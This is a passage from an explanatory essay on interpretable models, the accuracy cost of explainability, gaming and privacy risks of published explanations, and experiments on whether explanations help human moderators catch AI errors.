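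| Boosted trees (many small trees added together) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model (interpretable) | 73.8% |
| Single tree with seven end points (interpretable) | about 72% |

The first five results varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the order near the top means little. But these models relied on different information. Boosted trees depended most on an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, and the additive model on the number of recent credit enquiries. When many models are about equally accurate (a large Rashomon set), it is easier to find an interpretable one, but the reasons for a decision also depend partly on which model the lender chose.

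### Why restricting the choice can still raise the error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, start from a simple mathematical fact. If H is the set of all models an analyst might use and H_I contains only the interpretable ones, then

lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in H_I

If the best model in the larger set is itself interpretable, restricting the choice to interpretable models leaves the lowest achievable error unchanged. Otherwise, the restriction raises it.

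This is compatible with Rudin's results because analysts rarely find the best model in a class. They have to choose one using limited data, which adds a second error:

error of the chosen model = lowest error in the class + error from learning on limited data

A smaller class usually raises the first term and can reduce the second. These invented figures show how either side can come out ahead:

| Data | Model class | Lowest achievable error | Added by limited data | Total |
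|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | all models | 8% | 6% | 14% |
| Little | interpretable only | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Plenty | all models | 8% | 1% | 9% |
| Plenty | interpretable only | 10% | 0.5% | 10.5% |

Large platforms have plenty of data, so what matters most for them is whether an interpretable model can express the task at all. The earlier moderation example, with scores of 0.10, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90, poses no difficulty. This formula reproduces it exactly:

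score = 0.10 + 0.40 × slur + 0.10 × reports + 0.30 × (slur and reports together)

Nobody knows a comparably short formula that takes the pixels of a photograph and determines whether it shows nudity.

### How large the cost is on tabular data

Much of the recent evidence concerns generalised additive models. These give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

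The logistic regression for spam is a special case in which every curve is a straight line. With a curve, risk can fall steeply between ages 20 and 30 and then level off, and anyone can see this by plotting the curve. A popular version, the explainable boosting machine, can also add terms for pairs of features, like the slur-and-reports term above.

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared ten models on survey answers from 442,067 Americans. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who hasn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, a neural network 0.8432, and two leading versions of boosted trees 0.8430 and 0.8439. Removing two features that could only follow from a diagnosis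 lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models.

The interpretable model also helped the researchers understand a disparity between women and men. In one test, it detected 75.4 per cent of heart attacks among women and 89.0 per cent among men at the chosen threshold. The model's terms showed that sex affected the score partly in combination with age, general health and smoking. The researchers edited these terms and adjusted the starting score for each sex, which reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to about 1. The repair did not require an interpretable model, though, because setting separate thresholds for men and women worked equally well on opaque boosted trees.

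*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those for classification mostly performed alike, so analysts often have a real choice among them.

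Some studies do find a cost. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model. The strongest challenge comes from neural networks pretrained on huge collections of tables, many of them synthetic. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets, and the newest pretrained models had the best average results.

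The pretrained networks' advantage was largest when data were scarce or defaults rare. They bring in information from outside the dataset, so they can do well on small datasets, which would otherwise favour simple models. The calculation above does not allow for this outside information. With plenty of data the advantage can disappear. In the heart attack study, the best pretrained model scored only 0.001 higher than the explainable boosting machine. It also took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, compared with 0.1 seconds for the interpretable model.

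For data in tables, then, explainability reduces accuracy by anywhere from nothing to a few percentage points. These results come mostly from health and finance, but platforms also make decisions from tables. For example, a system that suspends fake accounts may use an account's age, its posts per hour and the share of its messages that people report. Platforms could follow Rudin's advice more easily for such decisions than for decisions about photographs, after testing the alternatives on their own data.

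### Text and images

Rudin does not extend her claim about simple models to all data. In the 2025 paper, she accepts that complex networks dominate computer vision and language processing, and she attributes this to the lack of noise in the data. If a picture contains a chair, the correct label is always "chair", so a complex model can keep improving without learning chance patterns.

Moderation does not fit this division neatly. Deciding whether a photograph shows an uncovered nipple is similar to the chair example, but reviewers often disagree about whether a post is hateful. By Rudin's reasoning, these noisy labels should favour simpler models. Yet the words of a post are not a table of meaningful features, because the same slur can be an attack, a quotation or a joke.

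Recent moderation studies cover the cost of running models more than interpretability. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) reports that DistilBERT, a small language model further trained on chat messages, was right 94.3 per cent of the time and cost less than one-260th as much to run as comparable large models rented online. However, the researchers tested the large models on only 100 messages, so a result of 90 per cent could be off by about six points either way. DistilBERT is also still opaque, because it is a neural network with tens of millions of learned numbers.

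Large models did better in *ToxiFrench* (2025), a test on French posts. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate, at 87 per cent, though most models tended to flag harmless posts as toxic. Smaller classifiers trained on the task remained competitive when the toxicity was unambiguous. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer language models may have widened the gap. OpenAI found that a well-trained classifier can outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which suggests that a larger model is not always better. However, such a classifier would usually be opaque too.

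Image classification offers one encouraging exception. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes vision networks that classify a picture by comparing it with examples learned in training, and that were as accurate as ordinary networks. These comparisons are part of the calculation, not an explanation added afterwards. But a person can see only which examples counted, not how the network measured their similarity to the picture.

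### Simple and neural recommenders

Some recommenders are simple enough to follow. One common kind suggests items similar to those a user has already chosen:

score of item i = sum of the similarities between i and each item in the user's history

If a recommender scores a film by adding up its similarity to each film the user has watched, a film with similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to two of them and zero to the rest scores 0.9. "Because you watched these two films" then fully explains the score. It doesn't explain how the system measures similarity, but that may be as simple as counting how many people watched both films in a pair.

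In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues examined neural recommenders presented at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce 12, and conceptually simple methods, such as nearest neighbours or linear models, could outperform 11 of those. The original researchers had often claimed progress, but none of the complex methods was consistently better than existing alternatives.

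The results in *Benchmarking LLMs in Recommendation Tasks* (Liu, 2025) are now mainly of historical interest. The paper tested up to 17 large models on five datasets covering fashion, news, video, books and music. Recommenders built on language models beat conventional ones by up to 5 per cent in predicting clicks. In predicting a user's next choice, they scored up to 170 per cent higher on a measure that rewards placing the right item near the top of a list of ten. The language models ran too slowly for real-time use. The conventional recommenders were not necessarily interpretable either, so these gains do not measure how much accuracy is lost by making a recommender explainable.

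*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) tested a more readable design, in which a language model describes the user's tastes in ordinary sentences and the recommender ranks items from that text. On data from the travel site TripAdvisor, its rankings were highly competitive with those of standard recommenders. A user could read this description and correct mistakes in it, but the model that ranks items from it remains opaque.

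Results on stored ratings also leave out much of what a platform's feed has to do, including handling new posts within seconds and balancing several goals. The 2019 study is a good reason to make companies compare complex recommenders with well-tuned simple ones, but it does not show that a large video platform could replace its recommender with a simple one today.

### Designs between simple and opaque

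Engineers do not have to choose between a short rule list and a completely opaque network. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed one compromise in 2020, the concept bottleneck model. A network first estimates a few concepts that people can name, and a simple formula then makes the decision from those concepts alone. For the breast cancer post on Instagram, the formula might be

z = −4 + 6 × nudity − 5 × health campaign

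Suppose the network estimates nudity at 0.97 and health campaign at 0.10. Then z is 1.32 and, by the same conversion as in the spam filter, the probability of a violation is 0.79. A moderator who sees these estimates can notice that the health campaign estimate is wrong and change it to 1. The probability then falls to 0.04, and the post stays up.

The compromise requires people to label thousands of training examples for every concept, and the model cannot use a concept that nobody thought to include. The step from the photograph to the concepts is still opaque. The concept estimates can also contain extra information, so a score of 0.97 for nudity may reflect more than nudity.

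*XNNTab* (2025) describes a similar design for tabular data that learns its own concepts, using the sparse autoencoders discussed earlier. The model was more accurate than interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, but slightly less accurate than boosted trees on several. Since the concepts come from the data, someone still has to work out what they mean.

A platform could also let a model decide only the cases it can handle and send the rest to people, as the two thresholds in the earlier moderation example do. It could use an interpretable model for clear cases, which would give those decisions an exact explanation, and keep moderators or more complex models for the rest. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that professional reviewers were more accurate than the models it tested, especially where context mattered, and recommends AI as a first filter with human oversight.

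This only works if the system can identify uncertain cases. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested a method that uses labelled cases to set a rule for which cases count as uncertain. For each person the model returns "yes", "no" or both, and its output should include the right answer 90 per cent of the time. An organisation can then have a human review every case where the model returns both. With one rule for everybody, the output included the right answer for 86 per cent of men and 82 per cent of people over 60. Separate rules for each group restored the intended rate. A platform might find similar gaps between languages, and users of some languages would then get too little human review.

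### Publishing a rule helps people to evade it

Explanations have costs besides accuracy. If a platform reveals how it detects spam, spammers can adjust their posts. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f. Contestant starts with features x and may change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), so Contestant chooses x′ to maximise

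f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f(x′) is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise. Jury wants its decisions to be correct for the original x, and has to choose f knowing that Contestant will respond.

Suppose a platform receives 100 posts. Sixty honest posts contain one link, 20 honest posts contain two, and 20 spam posts contain five. Getting a post through is worth 1 to its author, and removing a link costs 0.3. If nobody changes anything, a limit of two, three or four links separates spam from honest posts perfectly. After the platform publishes its limit, the results are different:

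| Most links allowed | Best response of spammers | Spam posts that get through | Honest authors who have to edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | remove 1 link, at a cost of 0.3 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | remove 3 links, at a cost of 0.9 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | give up, since removing 4 would cost 1.2 | 0 | 20 |

The platform can stop the spam by setting a stricter limit than it would otherwise need, but then 20 honest authors have to remove a link. If removing a link cost spammers only 0.15, they could delete all five for 0.75 and get past any limit. The number of links would then be useless as a published criterion, even though it worked perfectly when secret.

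Hardt and colleagues tried to train classifiers that withstand such behaviour. They proved that, without assumptions about how hard it is for users to change their features, finding even an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is likely to exist. In practice, a platform can give more weight to features that are hard to fake. For example, spammers can delete a link in a second, but to get an older account they have to wait or buy one.

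Rudin replies that if people can game a system, its designers probably chose poor criteria. Someone who improves their credit score should also become more creditworthy, and publishing good criteria encourages this. The reply works well for lending and perhaps for parts of a feed. If a platform rewarded accurate headlines, publishers who tried to rank higher would write more of them. The reply works less well for spam, because a spammer who removes links to pass a filter is still sending spam. Keeping the criteria secret does not solve this permanently, since spammers can post many variations and see which ones survive.

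### How explanations can reveal data or the model

An explanation can also reveal whose data a company used to train its model. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. This matters when being in the data is itself sensitive. For example, if a platform trained a classifier only on posts by people who had harmed themselves, learning that someone's post was in the training data would reveal something about their health.

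*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) was the first extensive study of how feature attributions make it easier to infer whether an example was in a model's training data. Training tends to push the model's scores for training examples away from the decision boundary, where small changes to the input have little effect. Gradient-based explanations measure these effects, so their values often vary less for training examples than for new ones. An attacker can make the inference by comparing that variation with a threshold. *SoK* (2026), a review of such attacks, reports that Integrated Gradients generally leaked less than plain gradients. Plain gradients were also among the methods that best reflected what a model had learned, so more faithful explanations may provide less privacy.

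Interpretable models carry privacy risks too. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study in which membership attacks succeeded more often against decision trees, and against simple models built to imitate black boxes, than against the black boxes. Rudin had suggested that privacy problems might be easier to detect and avoid with interpretable models. Both could be true, because attackers may find it easy to exploit the same flaws that the model's owner can easily see.

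*DeepLeak* (2026) lists other attacks that use explanations, including ones that reconstruct faces or infer a person's race or gender. It also lists defences based on differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that no single record has much influence on what the company releases. The noise makes each explanation less accurate, so the company has to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

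Rivals can use explanations to copy a model. Suppose a platform suspends accounts that exceed a secret daily limit of between 1 and 1,000 posts. A rival that sees only whether an account is suspended can halve the range with each attempt and find the limit in about ten attempts. A counterfactual explanation such as "your account would have stayed active with 37 fewer posts" reveals the limit in one attempt.

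Simple models are especially easy to copy, even without an explanation of their predictions. The logistic regression for spam has three unknown numbers, and a rival can calculate all three from the exact probabilities of three suitable comments: 0.047 for a comment with neither feature, 0.27 for one with only a link, and 0.18 for one with only a new account. Rudin acknowledges that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if they had to use transparent models. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

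### Who needs to see what

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, but secrecy can hide a poor product. COMPAS was a trade secret, yet three short rules predicted arrests about as well as it did. Its customers could not have learned this from its reputation or its price. Courts can examine trade secrets in individual cases, but the public does not learn from this whether a company needed an opaque model.

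Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger would forbid a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems to suit platforms better, because it would not force them to use a rule list on photographs. They could publish the comparison without revealing thresholds or training data. A regulator would need to check that the company had seriously tried to build the interpretable model, since a badly tuned one would make a black box look necessary even if it wasn't.

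Platforms can also limit what they disclose to each audience. A user may need only the rule that a post broke and one change that would have kept it up. A moderator can see more of the evidence, including user reports, and an auditor bound by confidentiality can examine the model, its thresholds and its error rates. This reduces gaming and copying but does not prevent them, because spammers with thousands of accounts can collect thousands of explanations. A platform could limit how many detailed explanations it gives to accounts that appear to be working together, while still telling each user which rule it applied.

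## Do explanations help human operators tell right outputs from wrong ones?

Platforms show moderators explanations partly to help them notice the system's mistakes. In many controlled experiments, however, explanations make people accept more of an AI's outputs, whether right or wrong. The main exceptions are tasks in which an explanation lets people check an answer faster than they could work it out themselves.

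### Measuring appropriate reliance

Operators rely on an AI appropriately if they accept its right outputs and overrule its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates these behaviours from trust, which is an attitude. A moderator may distrust a classifier but still follow it because the queue is long.

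Two rates describe an operator's behaviour: a, the share of right outputs the operator accepts, and c, the share of wrong outputs the operator corrects. If the AI is right in a proportion p of cases, then

team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × c

gap = a − (1 − c)

The gap is how often the operator accepts right outputs minus how often they accept wrong ones. It is zero for an operator who accepts everything or decides by tossing a coin.

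Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the platform adds explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 85% of 80 = 68 | 95% of 80 = 76 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 40% of 20 = 8 | 20% of 20 = 4 |
| Cases that end well | 76 | 80 |
| Gap | 85 − 60 = 25 points | 95 − 80 = 15 points |

The operators have become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Their accuracy rose only because they accepted more outputs, both right and wrong, so a study that reported only accuracy would make these explanations look successful. The AI would also have got 80 cases right without any operator.

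A team does better than the AI alone only if the operator corrects more errors than they introduce:

(1 − p) × c > p × (1 − a)

Human operators find it harder to improve on an AI's accuracy as the AI gets better. If the AI is right 98 per cent of the time, an operator who wrongly overrules 1 per cent of its right outputs has to catch more than 49 per cent of its errors to raise overall accuracy.

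These measures score reliance by its results, which can be unfair in a single case. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the AI counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the operator followed the AI when it was likely to do better than the operator would. Experienced photographers do something similar when they use automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. A moderator can do this only if the platform reveals where its classifier tends to fail.

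### What happened when researchers added explanations

Many early studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI's outputs came with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the participants, so they could improve by copying it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1 per cent of the time on their own and 74.6 per cent with an AI and its explanations, while the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time.

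Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as they were. Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, either words highlighted with LIME or text that an expert had chosen or written. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82 per cent and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either, at 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlights for that answer scored 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was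 right and less accurate when it was wrong.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an interpretable model, whose explanation is exact, gives better results. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. People who saw a formula with just two features were better at guessing what it would predict, but they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have made them more accurate.

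The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the strange layout. When they added a note in their last experiment saying that the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. Rudin's argument for interpretable models still holds for developers and auditors, who have time to study a formula, but for an operator working through a series of cases, a short warning about what was odd helped more than seeing the full calculation.

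The problem persists with newer AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices in used-car advertisements were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that 75 per cent of its verdicts were right. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw one verdict based on the photographs and one based on the technical specifications, each with a written explanation.

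| | Verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Gap | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |

This is close to the invented example above, except that the gap hardly moved and both groups did worse than the AI would have done alone. (The fall in corrections was not statistically significant across the study's four groups.)

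Mishra and colleagues also arranged the cases so that GPT-5.1 was equally accurate whether its photograph and specification verdicts agreed or not. Participants still followed it more when they saw the two verdicts agree, and seeing a disagreement did not make them more careful. Meta's enforcement system obtains a second opinion from a language model for some content, and showing moderators such opinions could have the same effect. A second opinion is useful only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

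Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In one of three experiments in Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8 per cent after they saw its explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. If a platform asks its moderators whether explanations help, they may therefore say yes even when the explanations haven't improved their decisions.

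### Human-AI teams across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 studies. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, human-AI teams performed worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Teams did better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the human, and worse when it was the AI.

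*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the earlier analysis to cover generative AI. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the results, and people checked small samples. The October 2026 version includes 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams of humans and AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever partner did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself.

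In this newer analysis, AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when it gave an explanation. But if the AI performs better than the people do, anything that makes them accept more of its outputs will increase this gain, as in the invented example. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams did better on both comparisons when humans and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. They treat these patterns as hypotheses, since experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

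### When an explanation makes an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer, and they think this accounts for most of these results. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer.

In their main example, an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either believe the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less time. Computer scientists know many problems like this, where finding a solution is slow but checking one is fast.

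Highlighted words can help in the same way or fail completely, depending on the question. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm the answer. But highlighting the three most enthusiastic phrases in a film review doesn't show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld sorted earlier experiments by whether the explanations allowed people to verify the answer:

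| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Experimental tasks | Tasks in which the team did better than both human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3, in which teams also did so without explanations |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were known. Knowing that an explanation worked makes it easier to conclude that it allowed verification. A fairer test would vary how hard the outputs are to check and measure how much the explanations help.

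*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes. Across five studies, 731 people chose the true exit from four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. In the first study, some participants saw only the AI's answer and others also saw its path. Seeing the path made no difference to overreliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares), which people could easily solve themselves, or in medium ones (25 by 25), where the researchers had expected a difference. In large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy.

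Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by saying that people weigh effort against benefits. People can solve the problem, check the AI's answer or accept it, and they tend to check when checking takes little effort compared with solving. Other studies in the series supported this account, finding that explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to use. For example, a drawn path takes less effort to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more money for being right. So overreliance depends partly on working conditions that an employer can change.

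The mazes were an ideal case, however. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who looked carefully could find the mistake. A language model's rationale for a wrong decision may contain no such visible mistake.

The LSAT results are harder to fit into this theory. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with 80 people, the AI was right on 60 per cent of the questions. Participants who saw explanations from ChatGPT-5 scored 72.5 per cent, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only its answers. They accepted 89.2 per cent of its right answers and corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones, both higher rates than in the answers-only group. A reader can check a logical argument against the question, which fits the theory. But participants who saw explanations written by experts scored only 55.5 per cent, and expert explanations brought no significant improvement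 in Bansal's experiment either. Nobody has shown what made the ChatGPT-5 explanations better. Each group had just 20 people, so the result needs repeating before a platform relies on it.

For moderation, the theory suggests that an explanation helps if a moderator can check it in a few seconds. If a system removes a photograph because it matches a known illegal image, a trained reviewer can compare the two. If it cites a phrase that likens an ethnic group to animals, the moderator can read the phrase. If it gives a toxicity score and shades the word "vermin" red, the moderator still has to work out whether the author is insulting people or describing rats.

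Checks of this kind also tend to cover only the evidence for a decision, not the evidence against it. The note "uncovered nipples in five of eight photographs" would let a moderator confirm that the breast cancer post contained nudity, but not see that the removal was wrong because an exception applied. Fok and Weld make a similar point about mazes with three exits. A path to one exit does little to show that it is the nearest, and people would need to see the shortest path to each. Similarly, a moderation tool should show the evidence that the rule applies and the evidence for each likely exception, such as the words about cancer in the post's title.

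Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Fok and Weld think an explanation can help with a single decision without being faithful to the model. A rationale that cites a real threat in a post is useful to a moderator even if the classifier reacted to something else, but it would mislead a developer trying to repair the classifier. This is a reason to test explanations separately for moderators and developers.

When careful reviewers disagree about whether a joke is hateful, there may be no verifiable answer. An explanation can show what they disagree about, but not which of them is right.

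### Confidence, first judgements and evidence

The simplest alternative to an explanation is a number showing how likely the output is to be right. The number has to be calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the outputs marked "80 per cent" are right. Neural networks' scores are often poorly calibrated, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct their classifier's scores before showing them to anyone.

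In their experiments, calibrated confidence did as well as any explanation and took no time to read. Cohen's results depended more on the task. When 100 people solved visual puzzles, those who saw probabilities for each possible answer corrected 37.5 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2 per cent for those who saw written explanations, though the differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance. On the LSAT questions, people corrected more errors with ChatGPT-5's explanations (47.5 per cent) than with probabilities (35.0 per cent).

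Platforms already use a model's confidence to decide which posts need review. But this doesn't help with mistakes the model makes confidently, which may include removing the breast cancer post.

A different approach is to ask operators for their own judgement before they see the AI's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's third experiment did this with 1,000 people, in order to measure how far the model's prediction moved them:

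weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. Someone who first thinks an apartment is worth $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has given the advice a weight of 0.25. On average, participants gave about the same weight to a simple visible formula as to a more complex hidden one. But those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd layout. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to make their own estimate before or after seeing the prediction.

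Other research has tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can use the AI's help, for instance by delaying the explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, it reduced acceptance of wrong outputs but also of right ones, and people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. It also takes more time, because a moderator who must judge every post before seeing the AI's verdict does the whole job unaided and then has to read the verdict too. The extra time may be worthwhile for appeals and account suspensions, but hardly for ordinary spam.

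Platforms can also show the evidence itself. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents they could open on the same screen. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. They used the verdict 73.4 per cent of the time when it was right and 35.7 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Adding a written explanation made no significant difference.

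In earlier studies, few people clicked on links to an AI's sources. Here 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim, probably in part because they didn't have to leave the page. But explanations reduced this checking. Without them, 83 per cent of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that had explanations. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much that access improved decisions. But some people read a summary instead of the evidence, which is a risk if the summary is wrong. Warren and colleagues also hid the sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

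The largest effect came from evidence linked to individual claims. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) had 90 people rate ten statements about visitors to a shopping website on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong. People who saw no explanations rated the wrong statements 1.63 on average, so they mostly believed them. The average was 0.03 among people who saw the computer code behind each statement, and −2.17 among those who saw citations showing the steps of the calculation. The citation group also rated the correct statements higher than the other groups did.

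However, the software had already identified the wrong statements, and the citations marked each error in red, so the participants had little left to find. A moderation system that could identify its own errors this way could correct them itself. The result is more relevant to checks that software can do reliably after a first draft, such as whether the words quoted in a rationale appear in the post.

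### Content moderators

Nearly all this research uses volunteers with little experience of the task. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices. Professional moderators know the rules better, but they also work faster and for longer, so they may not behave like people who answer 50 questions online.

In the first experiment on online toxicity, in 2020, Samuel Carton, Qiaozhu Mei and Paul Resnick showed people an unreliable classifier's predictions as they judged social media posts, and highlighted the words that had influenced those predictions. The highlights made the task feel easier but had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people agreed with the classifier.

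In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a task much like moderation in form. The 95 participants, 47 of them trained tutors, judged whether short messages in which tutors praised students met a written standard for good praise. GPT-4 suggested an answer and was right 80 per cent of the time.

Neither highlights nor written reasons significantly improved accuracy. Written reasons increased overreliance. Tutors accepted the AI's mistakes 66.0 per cent of the time when they saw only its label and 75.0 per cent when they also saw its reasons. The explanations also raised the tutors' average time per message from about 6 seconds to more than 10. For a moderator who reviews 1,000 posts a day, four extra seconds per post would add over an hour of work.

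The tutors were also slightly less accurate overall than the untrained participants (71.2 against 74.7 per cent), mainly because they overruled more of the AI's right answers. Expertise helps only if experts know when their judgement is better than the AI's. These figures are rough because the tutors were mostly young (22 on average) and the AI made only four mistakes in each condition.

Agostina Calabrese and colleagues (2024) measured how explanations affected the speed of professional moderators' decisions. General explanations, which named the rule a post had broken, did not affect their speed, and the moderators often ignored them. Structured explanations reduced decision time by 7.4 per cent. These marked the parts of the post that matched elements of the rule, such as the group under attack and the insult.

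The verification theory may explain why this result differs from Chen's. The structured explanation showed moderators where to look for each thing the rule required, so they did not have to search for it. It may also matter that they already knew the rules. A time saving of 7.4 per cent is valuable to a company with thousands of moderators, but it does not show that they caught more of the model's errors, because they could also have become faster by checking less.

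People can't review an AI's advice on every comment when there are millions, so Vivian Lai and colleagues (2022) asked participants to decide in advance which kinds of comment the AI could handle alone. Participants wrote keyword-based rules, using an interface that showed how the classifier behaved on matching comments. The classifier then acted by itself only where a rule applied. The researchers tested this approach, which they call conditional delegation, on comments like those in the training data and on comments from a different site. They found that it could improve on the classifier's own performance.

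The earlier example shows why this could work better than giving moderators advice on every case. Suppose the AI is again right in 80 of 100 cases, but 60 of these are of a kind it handles well:

| | AI decides | Moderators decide | Cases that end well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 57 of 60, and 23 of 40 | none | 80 |
| Conditional delegation | 57 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 87 |

The moderators are right in only 75 per cent of their cases, which is below the AI's overall rate. The team still does better because the moderators handle the cases where the AI is weak. They also review 40 cases instead of 100. This fits the finding in *AutoAnalysis* that dividing the work was associated with better results. The gain depends on identifying the right 60 cases to delegate to the AI and noticing when they change. If users invent a new meaning for a common word, a rule based on that word may send the AI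 cases it can no longer handle.

Explanations are more promising for people who write rules. A rule writer can spend an afternoon studying many explanations together to find where the classifier fails, which is closer to a developer's work than to judging one post in a few seconds.

### Laws that count on human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act, the GDPR and the DSA all rely to some extent on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes.

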